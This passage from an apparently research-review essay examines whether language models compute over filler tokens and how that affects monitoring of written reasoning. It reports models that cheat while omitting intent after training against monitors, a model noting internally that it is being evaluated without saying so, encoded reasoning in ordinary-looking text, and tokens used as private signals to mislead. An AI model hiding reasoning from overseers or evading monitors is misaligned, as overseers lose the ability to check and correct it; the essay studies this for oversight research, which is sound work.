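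But the lens probably makes results look later than they are, because a value can be present in some other form before it is readable as a token. The equations show that DeepSeek V3 can fit in more dependent steps than this example suggests. The table follows the chain from the earlier example and shows how often each value was among the five top-ranked numbers at the filler positions, based on 1,824 correct answers:

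| Step | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, given in the prompt | 50 | 22% |
| Multiply | 100 | 42% |
| Subtract, which gives the middle variable | 79 | 95% |
| Multiply | 158 | 86% |
| Subtract, which gives the answer | 129 | 65% |

The prompt states only one of the five values, the starting value, and it is the hardest to find, so the filler positions do more than store copies of the question. When Brauer and colleagues compared each problem with the readings from a different one, they found the right values no more than about 2% of the time, so the readings are specific to the problem. But these totals combine many layers and positions, so they don't show the order in which the model reached the values.

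The comparison with written reasoning is also fairly rough, because it covers only one task and relies on looking at averaged maps. Brauer and colleagues don't claim that the model uses different algorithms for dots and for written reasoning. Averaging could hide a sequence of steps if the model used different dots for the same step in different problems.

Training a model to reason in writing doesn't seem to change what it does with filler. When Brauer and colleagues suppressed Kimi K2.5's written reasoning, the model recalled the two atomic numbers at different filler positions and added them in late layers, as Kimi K2 does. They tested K2.5's internal vectors only on two-fact addition.

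### What the lens can't read

The hidden values in all four tasks are easy to name, such as a number, an element or a city. The same readings can also reveal these values to someone who doesn't know them in advance, which matters for monitoring. But the lens reads only the parts of a vector that correspond to tokens. It can't show computation in the attention pattern, and it would have trouble showing a goal or a set of probabilities over several possible answers.

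The logit lens also misses the early part of the process because it is unreliable in low layers, so Brauer and colleagues mostly used layers 30 to 60. The readings show 77 once the model has recalled it, but not how the model got from the word "iridium" to the number.

Many of the models that gain most from filler, such as Claude Opus 4.5, are closed, so only their developers can look inside them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives one example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was asked to "Count to five and introspect deeply". The model output only the count, but the Jacobian lens showed words such as "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness" until the last few layers, where the readings switched to the next token. A closed model can therefore hold other content in its vectors while it counts. But the prompt gave Sonnet 4.5 no problem to solve,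 so the example doesn't show whether it can calculate while counting.

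## At what scale or level of ability does the gain appear?

DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and the larger Claude models can use filler tokens, while GPT-5.1 and several other strong models showed no sign of doing so on the tasks tested. Ability seems to matter, but no clear threshold separates the models that benefit from those that don't. Two models with the same baseline accuracy can differ by more than five points in how much they gain.

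### A sharp start for repeats

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt suggests that models begin to benefit from repeats of the problem at a fairly sharp threshold of ability, and that all models above it benefit about equally. The benefit from filler tokens grows more smoothly with ability, then levels off at about the same size. Claude 3 Opus is the earliest model with a measurable gain, which came from repeats.

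Greenblatt compared the benefit across models using the time horizon, which is the length of problem, in human working time, that a model solves half the time. He didn't use percentage points because five points may be easy for one model to gain and hard for another. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated how many minutes each of the 907 competition problems would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME. Greenblatt then fitted a curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of that time and found where the curve crossed 50%. Repeats lengthened the time horizon by about 0.4 doublings, a factor of 2^0.4, or 1.32, so a model that had solved half of three-minute problems would solve half of problems that take about four minutes.

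That gain, 0.4 doublings of the time horizon, equals about five months of progress. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured time horizons without written reasoning for 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of questions. The horizon doubled every 373 days, reaching about three minutes with GPT-5.5, so 0.4 doublings take 149 days. This conversion is rough, because the uncertainty in the doubling time gives a range of 67 to 276 days, and the questions were not the ones Greenblatt used. Ward and colleagues didn't test filler. But if ability without written reasoning grows as steadily as their trend suggests, a sudden start to the gain from repeating the question would have to come from a more specific skill, such as using the second copy.

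It is unclear how abruptly the gain appears. Greenblatt left the three weakest models (GPT-3.5, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5) out of his chart of time horizons because he had too few problems that take under half a minute. These models should fall below the threshold, so the chart can't show whether they gain nothing or a little.

Claude 3 Opus's position is also uncertain. It gained 2.7 points (p = 0.016), and GPT-4.1 had almost the same result on the same problems (2.2 points, p = 0.017), so a threshold that includes one should include the other. But GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower on arithmetic with ten copies of the problem than with one.

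Weak models may also benefit from repeats in small doses. These are accuracies in percent on all 3,000 arithmetic problems:

| Copies of the problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.2 | 55.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 5.5 |

One extra copy raised the number of problems Haiku 3 solved by 18%, about the same as for Opus 4.5 (19%). With ten copies, Haiku 3 lost nearly all of that gain, while Opus 4.5 improved further. Greenblatt's comparison of models on arithmetic used ten copies, so it makes Haiku 3 look unable to use repeats at all. However, Haiku 3's gain with one extra copy was only 33 problems out of 3,000, so part of it may be luck.

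### Thirteen models on two tasks

Baherwani and colleagues made the other broad comparison, with filler instead of repeats. They gave 13 models 1,000 nested arithmetic problems and 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt had ten solved examples, and the filler was counting to 100. The table gives accuracy without filler, in percent, and the change with filler, in points:

| Model | Arithmetic: no filler | Change | Multiplication: no filler | Change |
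|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | +0.1 | 98.5 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | +30.0 | 65.7 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | +10.7 | 96.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | +11.2 | 71.8 | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | −1.8 | 70.6 | +7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | +8.7 | 61.0 | +4.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | −0.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | +3.0 | 33.2 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | −2.9 | 99.3 | −0.1 |
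| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | +0.6 | 77.0 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | +0.2 | 31.5 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | +1.5 | 42.2 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | −1.3 | 69.6 | −0.4 |

The asterisks mark models that don't accept prefill, so the experimenters couldn't force them to start with the answer. This makes Opus 4.6's arithmetic result nearly worthless, because Baherwani and colleagues discarded every reply that contained reasoning, and about 90% of the model's replies did when it had to count first.

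Opus 4.6 scored 91.7% with filler, with a standard error of 3.1 points. Since √(0.917 × 0.083 / 80) ≈ 0.031, that score must be based on only about 80 remaining answers out of 1,000. The same calculation gives about 400 for its score without filler. If Opus 4.6 reasoned mostly on hard problems, as Opus 4.5 did, the 80 problems were easier than average. The two scores therefore cover different sets of problems, and that difference probably accounts for most of the 30-point gain.

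The same check makes Opus 4.6's gain on multiplication more believable, because both scores are based on nearly all the problems. It also casts doubt on GPT-5.2's three-point gain on arithmetic, because the score with filler is based on only about 540 answers.

Some models score too high without filler to show a gain. GPT-5.5 got almost everything right, and so did Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3 Flash on multiplication. A task can therefore show a gain only within a certain range of ability, and showing one in stronger models requires harder tasks, such as the hash problems on which GPT-6 Astra still gained.

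The arithmetic results in the table, taken alone, look a lot like evidence of a threshold. Among models that started below 25%, the largest gain was GPT-5.2's three points, which is doubtful. Every model that started above 30% and had room to improve gained at least eight points, except DeepSeek V3.2. The multiplication results don't show this pattern. Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B all started at about 70%, and their scores changed by +10.0, +7.3 and −0.4 points. GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, started at 31.5% and gained 4.3 points, while its successor GLM-5 started higher and lost three points.

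Baherwani and colleagues use Qwen3.5-397B's arithmetic scores to argue that a model needs some minimum ability before filler can help. When they ran the model on their own machines, it solved 0.9% of the problems, and no kind of filler changed that. Through OpenRouter, the same model solved 18.9%, so part of a model's apparent ability depends on how a provider runs it. They present their table as evidence about each model separately, not as a ranking, and it covers only one kind of filler.

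### Same ability, different gains

Greenblatt noted that the threshold at which repeats start to help correlates with accuracy but isn't a fixed level of accuracy. In his tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 both solved 20.9% of the competition problems without repeats. With five copies of each problem, Sonnet gained 5.2 points and GPT-5.1 lost 0.6. Haiku 4.5 started higher than either, at 24.5%, and its gain of 1.1 points was not statistically significant.

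Two equally accurate models might have different strengths, since they can each solve a fifth of the problems without solving the same ones. The developer also seems to matter, because most of OpenAI's models gained nothing from filler. Outsiders can't tell whether this is due to the training data, the models' design or the way text is split into tokens.

The gain for a single model can also change with the task, so any threshold would differ between tasks. DeepSeek V3 gained 1.3 points from filler on Greenblatt's nested arithmetic but 30 points on the systems of equations that Brauer and colleagues gave it. Kimi K2.5 gained nothing on nested arithmetic and 15 points on the equations. Both tasks are chains of calculations, but most of the nested expressions may be far too hard for these models.

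Depth doesn't predict the gain either, though filler might be expected to help deeper models more because it can't add layers. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers and Qwen3-235B has 94, but DeepSeek V3 gains more reliably. It gained on all four of Brauer and colleagues' tasks, while Qwen3-235B gains only with certain kinds of filler on certain tasks. Total size fits these two models better, since DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and Qwen3-235B has 235 billion. But Qwen3 480B, which is twice the size of Qwen3-235B, gained little.

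On the competition problems, DeepSeek V3 gained more than Qwen3-235B from filler but less from repeats, so which model gains more depends on what comes before the answer.

### How a smooth improvement can look like a threshold

Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem with probability *p*⁵. Now suppose that filler adds 0.05 to *p* for every model, weak or strong:

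| Success per step, without and with filler | Problems solved without filler | With filler | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.55 | 3.1% | 5.0% | 1.9 |
| 0.60 → 0.65 | 7.8% | 11.6% | 3.8 |
| 0.70 → 0.75 | 16.8% | 23.7% | 6.9 |
| 0.80 → 0.85 | 32.8% | 44.4% | 11.6 |
| 0.90 → 0.95 | 59.0% | 77.4% | 18.3 |

Filler has the same effect on each step in every row, but the gain on whole problems is nearly ten times as large in the last row as in the first. A test might easily miss the gain in the first row. On 600 arithmetic problems, Haiku 3.5's two-point gain from repeats only just reached significance (p = 0.034), and its 1.2-point gain from filler didn't (p = 0.16). Someone who tested these five imaginary models and marked each result as significant or not would probably report a threshold near the top of the table, even though the gain grows gradually.

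Multiplying success rates across steps could explain most of the gap between Opus 4.5's gain from filler and Haiku 3.5's, though perhaps not all of it. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, Opus went from 46.8% to 58.7% with filler. If each problem took five equally hard steps, its success rate per step rose from 0.859 to 0.899, an increase of 0.04. The same increase per step would take Haiku from 8.0% to 11.0%, a gain of three points compared with Opus's twelve. Haiku actually gained 1.2 points. This is only a rough estimate, because the real problems have five to seven operations and some are harder than others.

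GPT-5.1 started at 15.7%, and a rise of 0.04 per step would have taken it to about 21%, a five-point gain that would have been easy to see on 600 problems. Instead its accuracy fell to 14.2%, so the scoring of whole problems can't explain why it failed to gain. The scoring also can't explain why Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5.1 differ, since they started from the same accuracy on the same problems.

The example also assumes that filler adds a fixed amount to the accuracy of each step, which could be wrong. If filler instead halved the error rate of each step, a model at 0.5 per step would rise to 0.75 and solve 24% of the problems instead of 3%, a bigger gain than that of the model that goes from 0.90 to 0.95. Weak models should then gain a great deal, and their small gains would be good evidence for a threshold. The comparisons across models score only the final answers, so they don't show which assumption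 is closer to the truth.

### Small open models

Jang and colleagues concluded, contrary to Greenblatt, that small models benefit most. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the five models come from four developers and only the two Qwen models belong to the same family. The larger models also had less room to improve, which can be allowed for by measuring the share of each model's errors that filler removed. On the MMLU exam questions, 64 spaces removed 5.5% of errors for SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), 5.7% for Llama (8 billion) and 1.3% for the larger Qwen model (32 billion). Gemma (4 billion) and the smaller Qwen model (14 billion) made more errors with filler. By this measure, the smallest model no longer has an advantage over Llama, and the gains show no steady trend with size.

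The type of filler also mattered. Padding tokens, which software normally uses to make texts equal in length, badly reduced accuracy in most of the models when there were more than 64 of them. Llama, however, did best with this filler. Jang and colleagues attribute this to Llama's lack of a separate padding token, which led the software to insert Llama's end-of-text token instead. This difference is unrelated to scale, but it could easily look like an effect of scale in a comparison of a few models.

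They also asked *when* in training the gain appears, which hardly anyone else has done. OLMo 2 is an open model with 13 billion parameters, and its developers published copies of it from throughout its training. Jang and colleagues gave these copies the ARC science questions with 64 line breaks as filler:

- In the first stage of pretraining, which covers about 5 trillion tokens, the line breaks lowered accuracy.
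- In the second stage, of about 300 billion tokens, accuracy with filler caught up from around the middle onwards and slightly passed the ordinary score.
- In instruction tuning, where the model learns to follow requests, all 14 copies scored about one point higher with filler than without it.

They take this to mean that a model needs broad exposure to text and some skill with language before it can use the extra positions.

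The evidence is weak, because one percentage point is only about 12 of the 1,172 questions. The 14 copies from instruction tuning are nearly the same model and answered the same questions, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be. Much of the change over training is the filler no longer doing harm, which may mean only that the model learned to tolerate a long run of line breaks, not to compute over them. The line breaks could also have shifted the model's preference among the answer letters, as the spaces may have done in SmolLM2.

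### Size, pretraining or later training?

Size alone isn't enough for a model to gain from filler tokens. The 175-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic's researchers tested in 2023 gained nothing from dots, while DeepSeek V3, which uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, gains a lot on some tasks. The two tests used different questions and prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable.

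Size may still help among models from the same developer. Haiku models are the smallest in each Claude generation, and none of them shows a clear gain from filler. Haiku 4.5 scored higher on the competition problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older mid-tier model (24.5% against 23.3%), but gained only about one point from repeats, while Sonnet gained four. That would fit if the use of repeats depended partly on size and not just on math ability, but Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes, and the two models also had different training.

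Some models gain from filler without having been trained to reason in writing. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both gain from it, though, as Brauer and colleagues point out, neither had the reinforcement learning that teaches reasoning models to work through problems at length. On sums of two atomic numbers, filler raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27% to 36%, and it raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, which did have that training, from 39% to 48%. The reasoning training therefore raised the model's accuracy but left the gain from filler about the same.

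That leaves pretraining and instruction tuning, which both Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 have been through. One way to separate them is to test a base model, which has had only pretraining. A forum post from January 2026, *attempting base model inference scaling with filler tokens*, tried to improve four base models with filler. It used ordinary text rather than questions and repeated every token, so that "The quick brown" became "The The quick quick brown brown". It then measured how well each model predicted the real tokens, leaving the copies out of the score.

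Without further training, the copies made the predictions much worse, probably because the models had hardly ever seen such text. Each model was then fine-tuned on doubled text with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Control versions given the same fine-tuning on ordinary text performed as they had before, which shows that the choice of training text made no difference. The models trained on doubled text returned to roughly their original level, and only a DeepSeek model improved on it, marginally.

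This result suggests that the ability is hard to add with a little fine-tuning, and it fits the weak results that Goyal and colleagues got when they added pauses only in fine-tuning. But it is weak evidence about whether pretraining produces the ability, because most words in ordinary text need no calculation to predict, and even a large benefit on the few that do would hardly change the average. The copies also came after every word instead of after a complete question, so at most of the extra positions the model had no complete problem to work on. The post lists other possible reasons for the failure, such as too little training or the limits of LoRA.

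The OLMo 2 results are weak evidence that the gain comes from pretraining, since filler had stopped doing harm before instruction tuning began. But OLMo 2 gained only one point, on questions that mostly test knowledge, so its results may have no bearing on how DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on equations.

A model's design can matter more than its scale or ability. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) describes an addition to already trained language models that carries some of their internal state from each position to the next. In a model with this addition, each filler token adds a sequential step as well as room for parallel computation. The researchers fine-tuned one model with the addition and one without it on examples where filler replaced part of the written reasoning. Both then had to answer immediately after up to 1,024 filler tokens. Filler raised accuracy by 10 points in the model with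 the addition and lowered it in the ordinary transformer.

The gain appeared on all five of the larger problem sets but not on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems and on which both models got worse. Setting the carried state to zero at the filler positions removed the gain. A model with this kind of feedback may need a different level of scale or ability than an ordinary transformer before filler helps it.

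### What small models can tell us about large ones

Small models are useful because researchers can control how they learn. Researchers used this control to find that a model needs parallel written steps to learn to use dots, and that pauses work best from the start of pretraining. They could not have found either by studying a finished model from Anthropic or Google. Small models can also prove that something is possible. A four-layer transformer solved 3SUM over a row of dots, so the architecture does not rule it out.

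Small models trained to use filler tokens are a poor guide to what a large model does without special training. They learned from examples made for the purpose, whereas DeepSeek V3 and Opus 4.5 acquired the ability from training that, as far as is publicly known, was not designed to teach it. The two kinds of model may do quite different things at the filler positions. A small model may also lack the basic skills that a test requires. If it can't recall atomic numbers or add reliably, a test on sums of atomic numbers will show no gain, whatever it does at the filler positions.

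A failure in a small model therefore isn't evidence that a larger one will fail. Even the null results of 2023, which came from some of the best models of the time, didn't predict how Claude models would perform two years later. A gain in a small model is also hard to generalize to larger ones, because it may have a different cause.

Looking inside small models may be a better way to detect filler use than scoring their answers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studied a related ability in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model plans in this sense if it represents a word such as "accountant" before writing it, and this causes it to write "an" instead of "a". Planning improved with size, but the less successful models with 4 and 8 billion parameters already contained early versions of the mechanism. If filler use develops in the same way, researchers might find question-specific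 values at the dots in a model that is still too weak for filler to improve its answers. Planning a word is a different skill, though, and the paper didn't test filler.

Even a large model can be a poor stand-in for another. Baherwani and colleagues ran their experiments on model internals with Qwen3-235B. In their comparison of models, counting was the most useful filler for Opus 4.5 but didn't help Qwen3-235B, so their results with attention masks may not apply to Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 are probably better stand-ins for the closed models because, as with Opus 4.5, filler helps them only when it comes after the question.

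## How far does this weaken the monitoring of written reasoning?

Developers check on their models partly by reading the reasoning those models write, and filler lets a model do extra work that doesn't appear in it. So far the extra work is small. Newer models can do much more than older ones without writing out their reasoning, even with no filler, and some researchers are training models to reason in tokens or vectors that people can't read. Both developments are probably bigger problems for this kind of monitoring than filler is.

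### The case for reading a model's reasoning

A model that is about to cheat on a programming test sometimes writes down its plan, and a person or a second model can read the plan and step in. Korbak and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued for this kind of oversight in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They expected it to work because transformers need written text as working memory on hard tasks, and tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks even when they don't have to.

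"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" (2025) calls the opportunity to monitor written reasoning "fragile" because further training could destroy it. Baker and colleagues (2025), for example, found that strong training against a monitor can produce a model that still cheats but leaves its intent out of the text.

Written reasoning also often leaves out part of how a model reached its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints into prompts and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. In some settings, models mentioned the hints they used less than 20% of the time.

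Emmons and colleagues (2025) answered this objection in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Using a hint takes so little computation that a model can do it in one forward pass, and the text that follows may only be a justification. They expect some kinds of serious harm to take many dependent steps, which a model can't complete in one pass and so has to write down. To test this, they repeated earlier experiments with harder versions of the bad behaviour, and the models' reasoning then revealed it. Models could still learn to hide their intentions, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed human-written strategies or repeated optimization against the monitor.

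On this view, an overseer can monitor a model without a complete account of its reasoning, as long as the dangerous tasks are too hard for the model to do without writing.

### What filler changes

Filler lets models solve some problems that they couldn't otherwise solve without writing out their reasoning. It makes no difference to monitoring on problems that a model could already answer immediately, because an overseer learns nothing from either an immediate answer or a row of dots. It matters for problems like the roughly 82 out of 907 in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that Claude Opus 4.5 got right only with filler, where an overseer might have expected to see some working.

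Written reasoning raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the same problems by 45 points, compared with 6 for filler tokens. Baherwani and colleagues also describe the gains from filler as small next to those from written reasoning.

Ward and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, solves half of the problems that take a person about three minutes. If filler lengthened this time horizon by 0.4 doublings, as repeats did for the models Greenblatt tested, it would be about four minutes.

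Ordinary progress moves the limit more than filler does. At Ward and colleagues' rate of one doubling every 373 days, models would go from three minutes to an hour in about 4.4 years. Filler would shorten that to about 4.0 years. This is a long extrapolation from short test questions, but it suggests that filler is worth months of progress rather than years.

Emmons and colleagues' argument still mostly holds for large projects under a four-minute limit. Breaking into a well-defended computer network, for instance, takes people much longer than that. A standard transformer can't get around the limit by writing more filler, because filler adds no layers. It would have to write down its intermediate results. It could do that in a secret code, and Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained models to encode reasoning steps in ordinary-looking text. Such text is no longer filler, though, because it carries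 information.

The argument is weaker for short computations. A model may need very little computation to detect that it is being tested, and detecting this could change everything it does afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases from a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model internally classified its situation as an evaluation but didn't write this down.

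Filler tokens therefore matter most for tasks that are too hard to answer immediately but don't need a long written plan. In an artificial test by Baherwani and colleagues, filler also helped a model meet a second requirement that its visible output never mentioned.

### Models that need less writing to begin with

OpenAI has studied what makes written reasoning less useful to overseers. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) used two rough measures: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning looks like. Base models that predict text better also solve problems better without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control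 over its written reasoning.

Wang, Low and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. This is awkward for OpenAI, because they describe monitorability in the same report as a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are its arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

Two recent models fit this forecast. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

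Astra was already the subject of debate in September. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers believed the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. She pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI did publish tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a chapter of more than 25 pages on monitorability, with separate tests for ordinary conditions and for models that try to evade a monitor.

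Astra could do nearly as much without writing out its reasoning even if filler were removed from every prompt. It answers questions with four or five hops without any filler, and counting to 1,000 added only 4.5 points on the hash problems.

### Would a model write filler unprompted?

In most experiments so far, the researchers supplied the filler, which an overseer could prevent by controlling the prompt. Filler that the model writes itself would be harder to prevent.

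Models can write filler and still benefit from it. Kimi K2.5 did so in 71% of attempts when Brauer and colleagues asked it to, and Opus 4.5 gained about as much from "pause" words it wrote itself as from the same words when Baherwani and colleagues supplied them.

However, both models were following instructions. Kimi K2.5 saw solved examples that contained filler and was instructed not to reason in words. These results show that a model can generate its own filler to compute with when asked, but they are not evidence that it would do so unprompted.

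Ordinary training does little to favor hidden computation in filler tokens, because a model that is free to write will usually earn more reward by reasoning in words than by writing dots. That could change if developers penalized long answers or certain content in the reasoning. Even then, the model would have to learn to use the filler well, and direct attempts to teach this to Qwen3-235B failed.

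Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether pressure from a monitor would lead a model to hide work in ordinary-looking text. They gave Qwen3-235B two school math problems at once and asked for reasoning and an answer for each, but rewarded only the second answer. GPT-4o read the reasoning about the first problem, and the reward fell if that text contained anything relevant to the second. A model that could hide its work might have used its reasoning about the first problem to start on the second.

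Instead, the model filled the first text with empty phrases and solved the second problem with 96.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 94.4% when the researchers deleted the first text, but putting a single random token in its place fully restored it, so the content of that text did not matter. When a different reward favoured a second text that was short relative to the total, the model just made the first text longer.

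These results are only mildly reassuring, because the model could still reason openly about the second problem and the problems were easy for it, so it had little need to hide anything. In a separate test, however, the reward favoured reasoning that would mislead another model, and Qwen3-235B learned to use words such as "wait" as private signals about which parts of its own text to ignore.

Filler that looks like ordinary output would be harder to detect than a long row of dots. Software could flag the dots, and an overseer could delete them and check whether the answer got worse, as Baherwani and colleagues did with the first text. But other text also works as filler. Opus 4.5 gained as much from 300 words of lorem ipsum as from counting, and 240 lines of unrelated output let it solve arithmetic problems with about one more operation. An agent already writes thousands of tokens during a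 normal task. Some of them might serve as filler without looking like it, and an overseer can't delete them all.

### Reading the dots instead of the text

The text at a filler position is empty, but the model's internal vectors there are not. Brauer and colleagues found hidden values such as 77, the atomic number of iridium, by looking for them with the logit lens. An overseer usually wouldn't know what to look for, so they also built a procedure that starts from the vectors alone and needs no training or correct answers. It has four stages:

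1. **Save the vectors.** Run the model and record its vector at every layer and every filler position. Each vector has about 7,000 numbers, so ten dots in a model with 60 layers give about 4 million.
2. **Turn them into tokens.** Apply the logit lens to layers 30 to 60, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Then subtract the token's average probability at the same layer and position across all the questions. If a line break gets 40% on every question, it drops to zero. If "77" gets 30% on this question and 2% on average, it keeps 28 points.
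3. **Combine the positions.** Add up these scores across all the layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals. A value that appears faintly at many dots can then rank as high as one that appears strongly at a few.
4. **Interpret the list.** Give the 50 tokens and their scores to another language model, called the judge, and ask which numbers or concepts the first model was working on.

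The judge was either Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. It saw neither the question nor the answer, although a real overseer would have both. The table shows how often the hidden value was among the two top-ranked tokens without a judge, and how often it was among the judge's top two guesses. For sums of two facts, both atomic numbers had to be there. All the figures are percentages of questions that the model answered correctly:

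| Task and model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

Recovery ranges from about 35% to 85% without a judge and from 82% to 94% with Sonnet as the judge. When the judge got shuffled tokens, it was right about 1% of the time. Many of the misses were close, such as another value from the same calculation or a number that was off by one.

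### How much of this comes from the judge?

Sonnet more than doubled the recovery rate on DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums, so it's fair to ask whether it read the values from the list or worked them out in some other way. Brauer and colleagues ran two controls on these sums:

| What the Sonnet judge received | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 82.3 | 90.0 |
| Only the numbers in the list | 36.4 | 73.1 |
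| The full list, with random numbers in place of the two atomic numbers | 39.2 | 28.2 |

With only the numbers, the judge did no better than the simple top-two count. To do better, it also needed the words, since "Neptune" near the top of the list suggests neptunium and therefore 93. The judge added almost nothing on the equations, where the nonsense variable names give no such clues.

Brauer and colleagues conclude from these controls that the judge chooses among numbers already in the list and doesn't generate them. That seems slightly too strong. In the last row the atomic numbers were gone, yet the judge still named both in 39% of cases for DeepSeek V3, presumably by working them out from element names. Those names still come from the model's vectors, so they are useful to an overseer. But working out the numbers depends on the judge's knowledge of the subject, which an overseer couldn't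 count on with unfamiliar material.

Other conditions of the test were also favourable. Each question had a hidden value that is easy to name, and neither model was trying to hide anything. Brauer and colleagues restrict their claims to such cases and leave open whether the procedure would work on a model that chose its filler strategically or had been trained in a way that made its hidden computation look harmless. No single token represents an intention to deceive as "77" represents a number, although a good judge might infer the intention from related words in the list.

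### How reliable are the tools for reading vectors?

Natural language autoencoders, the tool that revealed Opus 4.6's unspoken belief about being in an evaluation, may be better suited to such cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an internal vector in writing, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Omitting something important makes the rebuilt vector less accurate, so training favours more complete descriptions.

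The result is a passage of ordinary text rather than a list of tokens, so it can describe a belief or a plan. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the description to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods. They also released trained versions for several open models so that outsiders can use the method.

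Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to tools that inspect a model's vectors. Lindsey explains that these tools are becoming more urgent because reading a model's outputs and reasoning may catch fewer problems as more of its thinking goes unwritten. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for turning vectors into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

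Filler computation is probably one of the easier targets for such tools, because an overseer can see exactly where the dots are and knows that they mean nothing as text. But for closed models, usually only the developer can use these tools.

### Reasoning in abstract tokens

Filler tokens barely change the depth of a model's computation, which limits how much reasoning the model can hide by using them. Trained latent reasoning, in which a model learns to reason in something other than readable text, doesn't have this limit.

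*Thinking Without Words*, from IBM, describes one version. In its example, a car drives from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in total. An ordinary reasoning model sets up an equation and solves it in eight written steps, getting a distance of 120 km. The IBM model writes 13 tokens with names such as C, AE and BB, then gives the same answer.

The new tokens mean nothing at first, so the researchers have to make them useful:

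1. They place a written solution before a string of abstract tokens, followed by the answer. The abstract tokens can attend to the written solution, but the answer can't. Anything the answer takes from the solution has to come through the abstract tokens.
2. They remove the written solution, have the model produce abstract tokens from the question alone, and train it to answer from those. They then repeat both steps.
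3. They use reinforcement learning to favour strings of abstract tokens that lead to good answers.

The trained models did about as well on math problems, multi-hop questions and instruction-following as with written reasoning, and used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

Abstract tokens look like filler to a reader, but which ones the model generates depends on the problem, and each one feeds back into the first layer. They can therefore carry results forward just as written words do.

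### Reasoning in vectors

Other methods drop tokens altogether. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the model's final vector straight back in as the next input. A vector has room for far more information than a token. One token chosen from a set of 64 abstract tokens can carry at most 6 bits, while a vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers has room for about 131,000. In practice a vector would carry far less usable information than that, and according to *Thinking Without Words*, such methods still perform worse than written reasoning.

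For the 60-layer model from the earlier examples, the different methods compare as follows. The last column gives the longest chain of steps that never passes through readable text:

| What comes before the answer | Longest chain, in layers | Longest unreadable chain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 filler tokens | 60 | 60 |
| 100 tokens of written reasoning | 6,060 | 60 |
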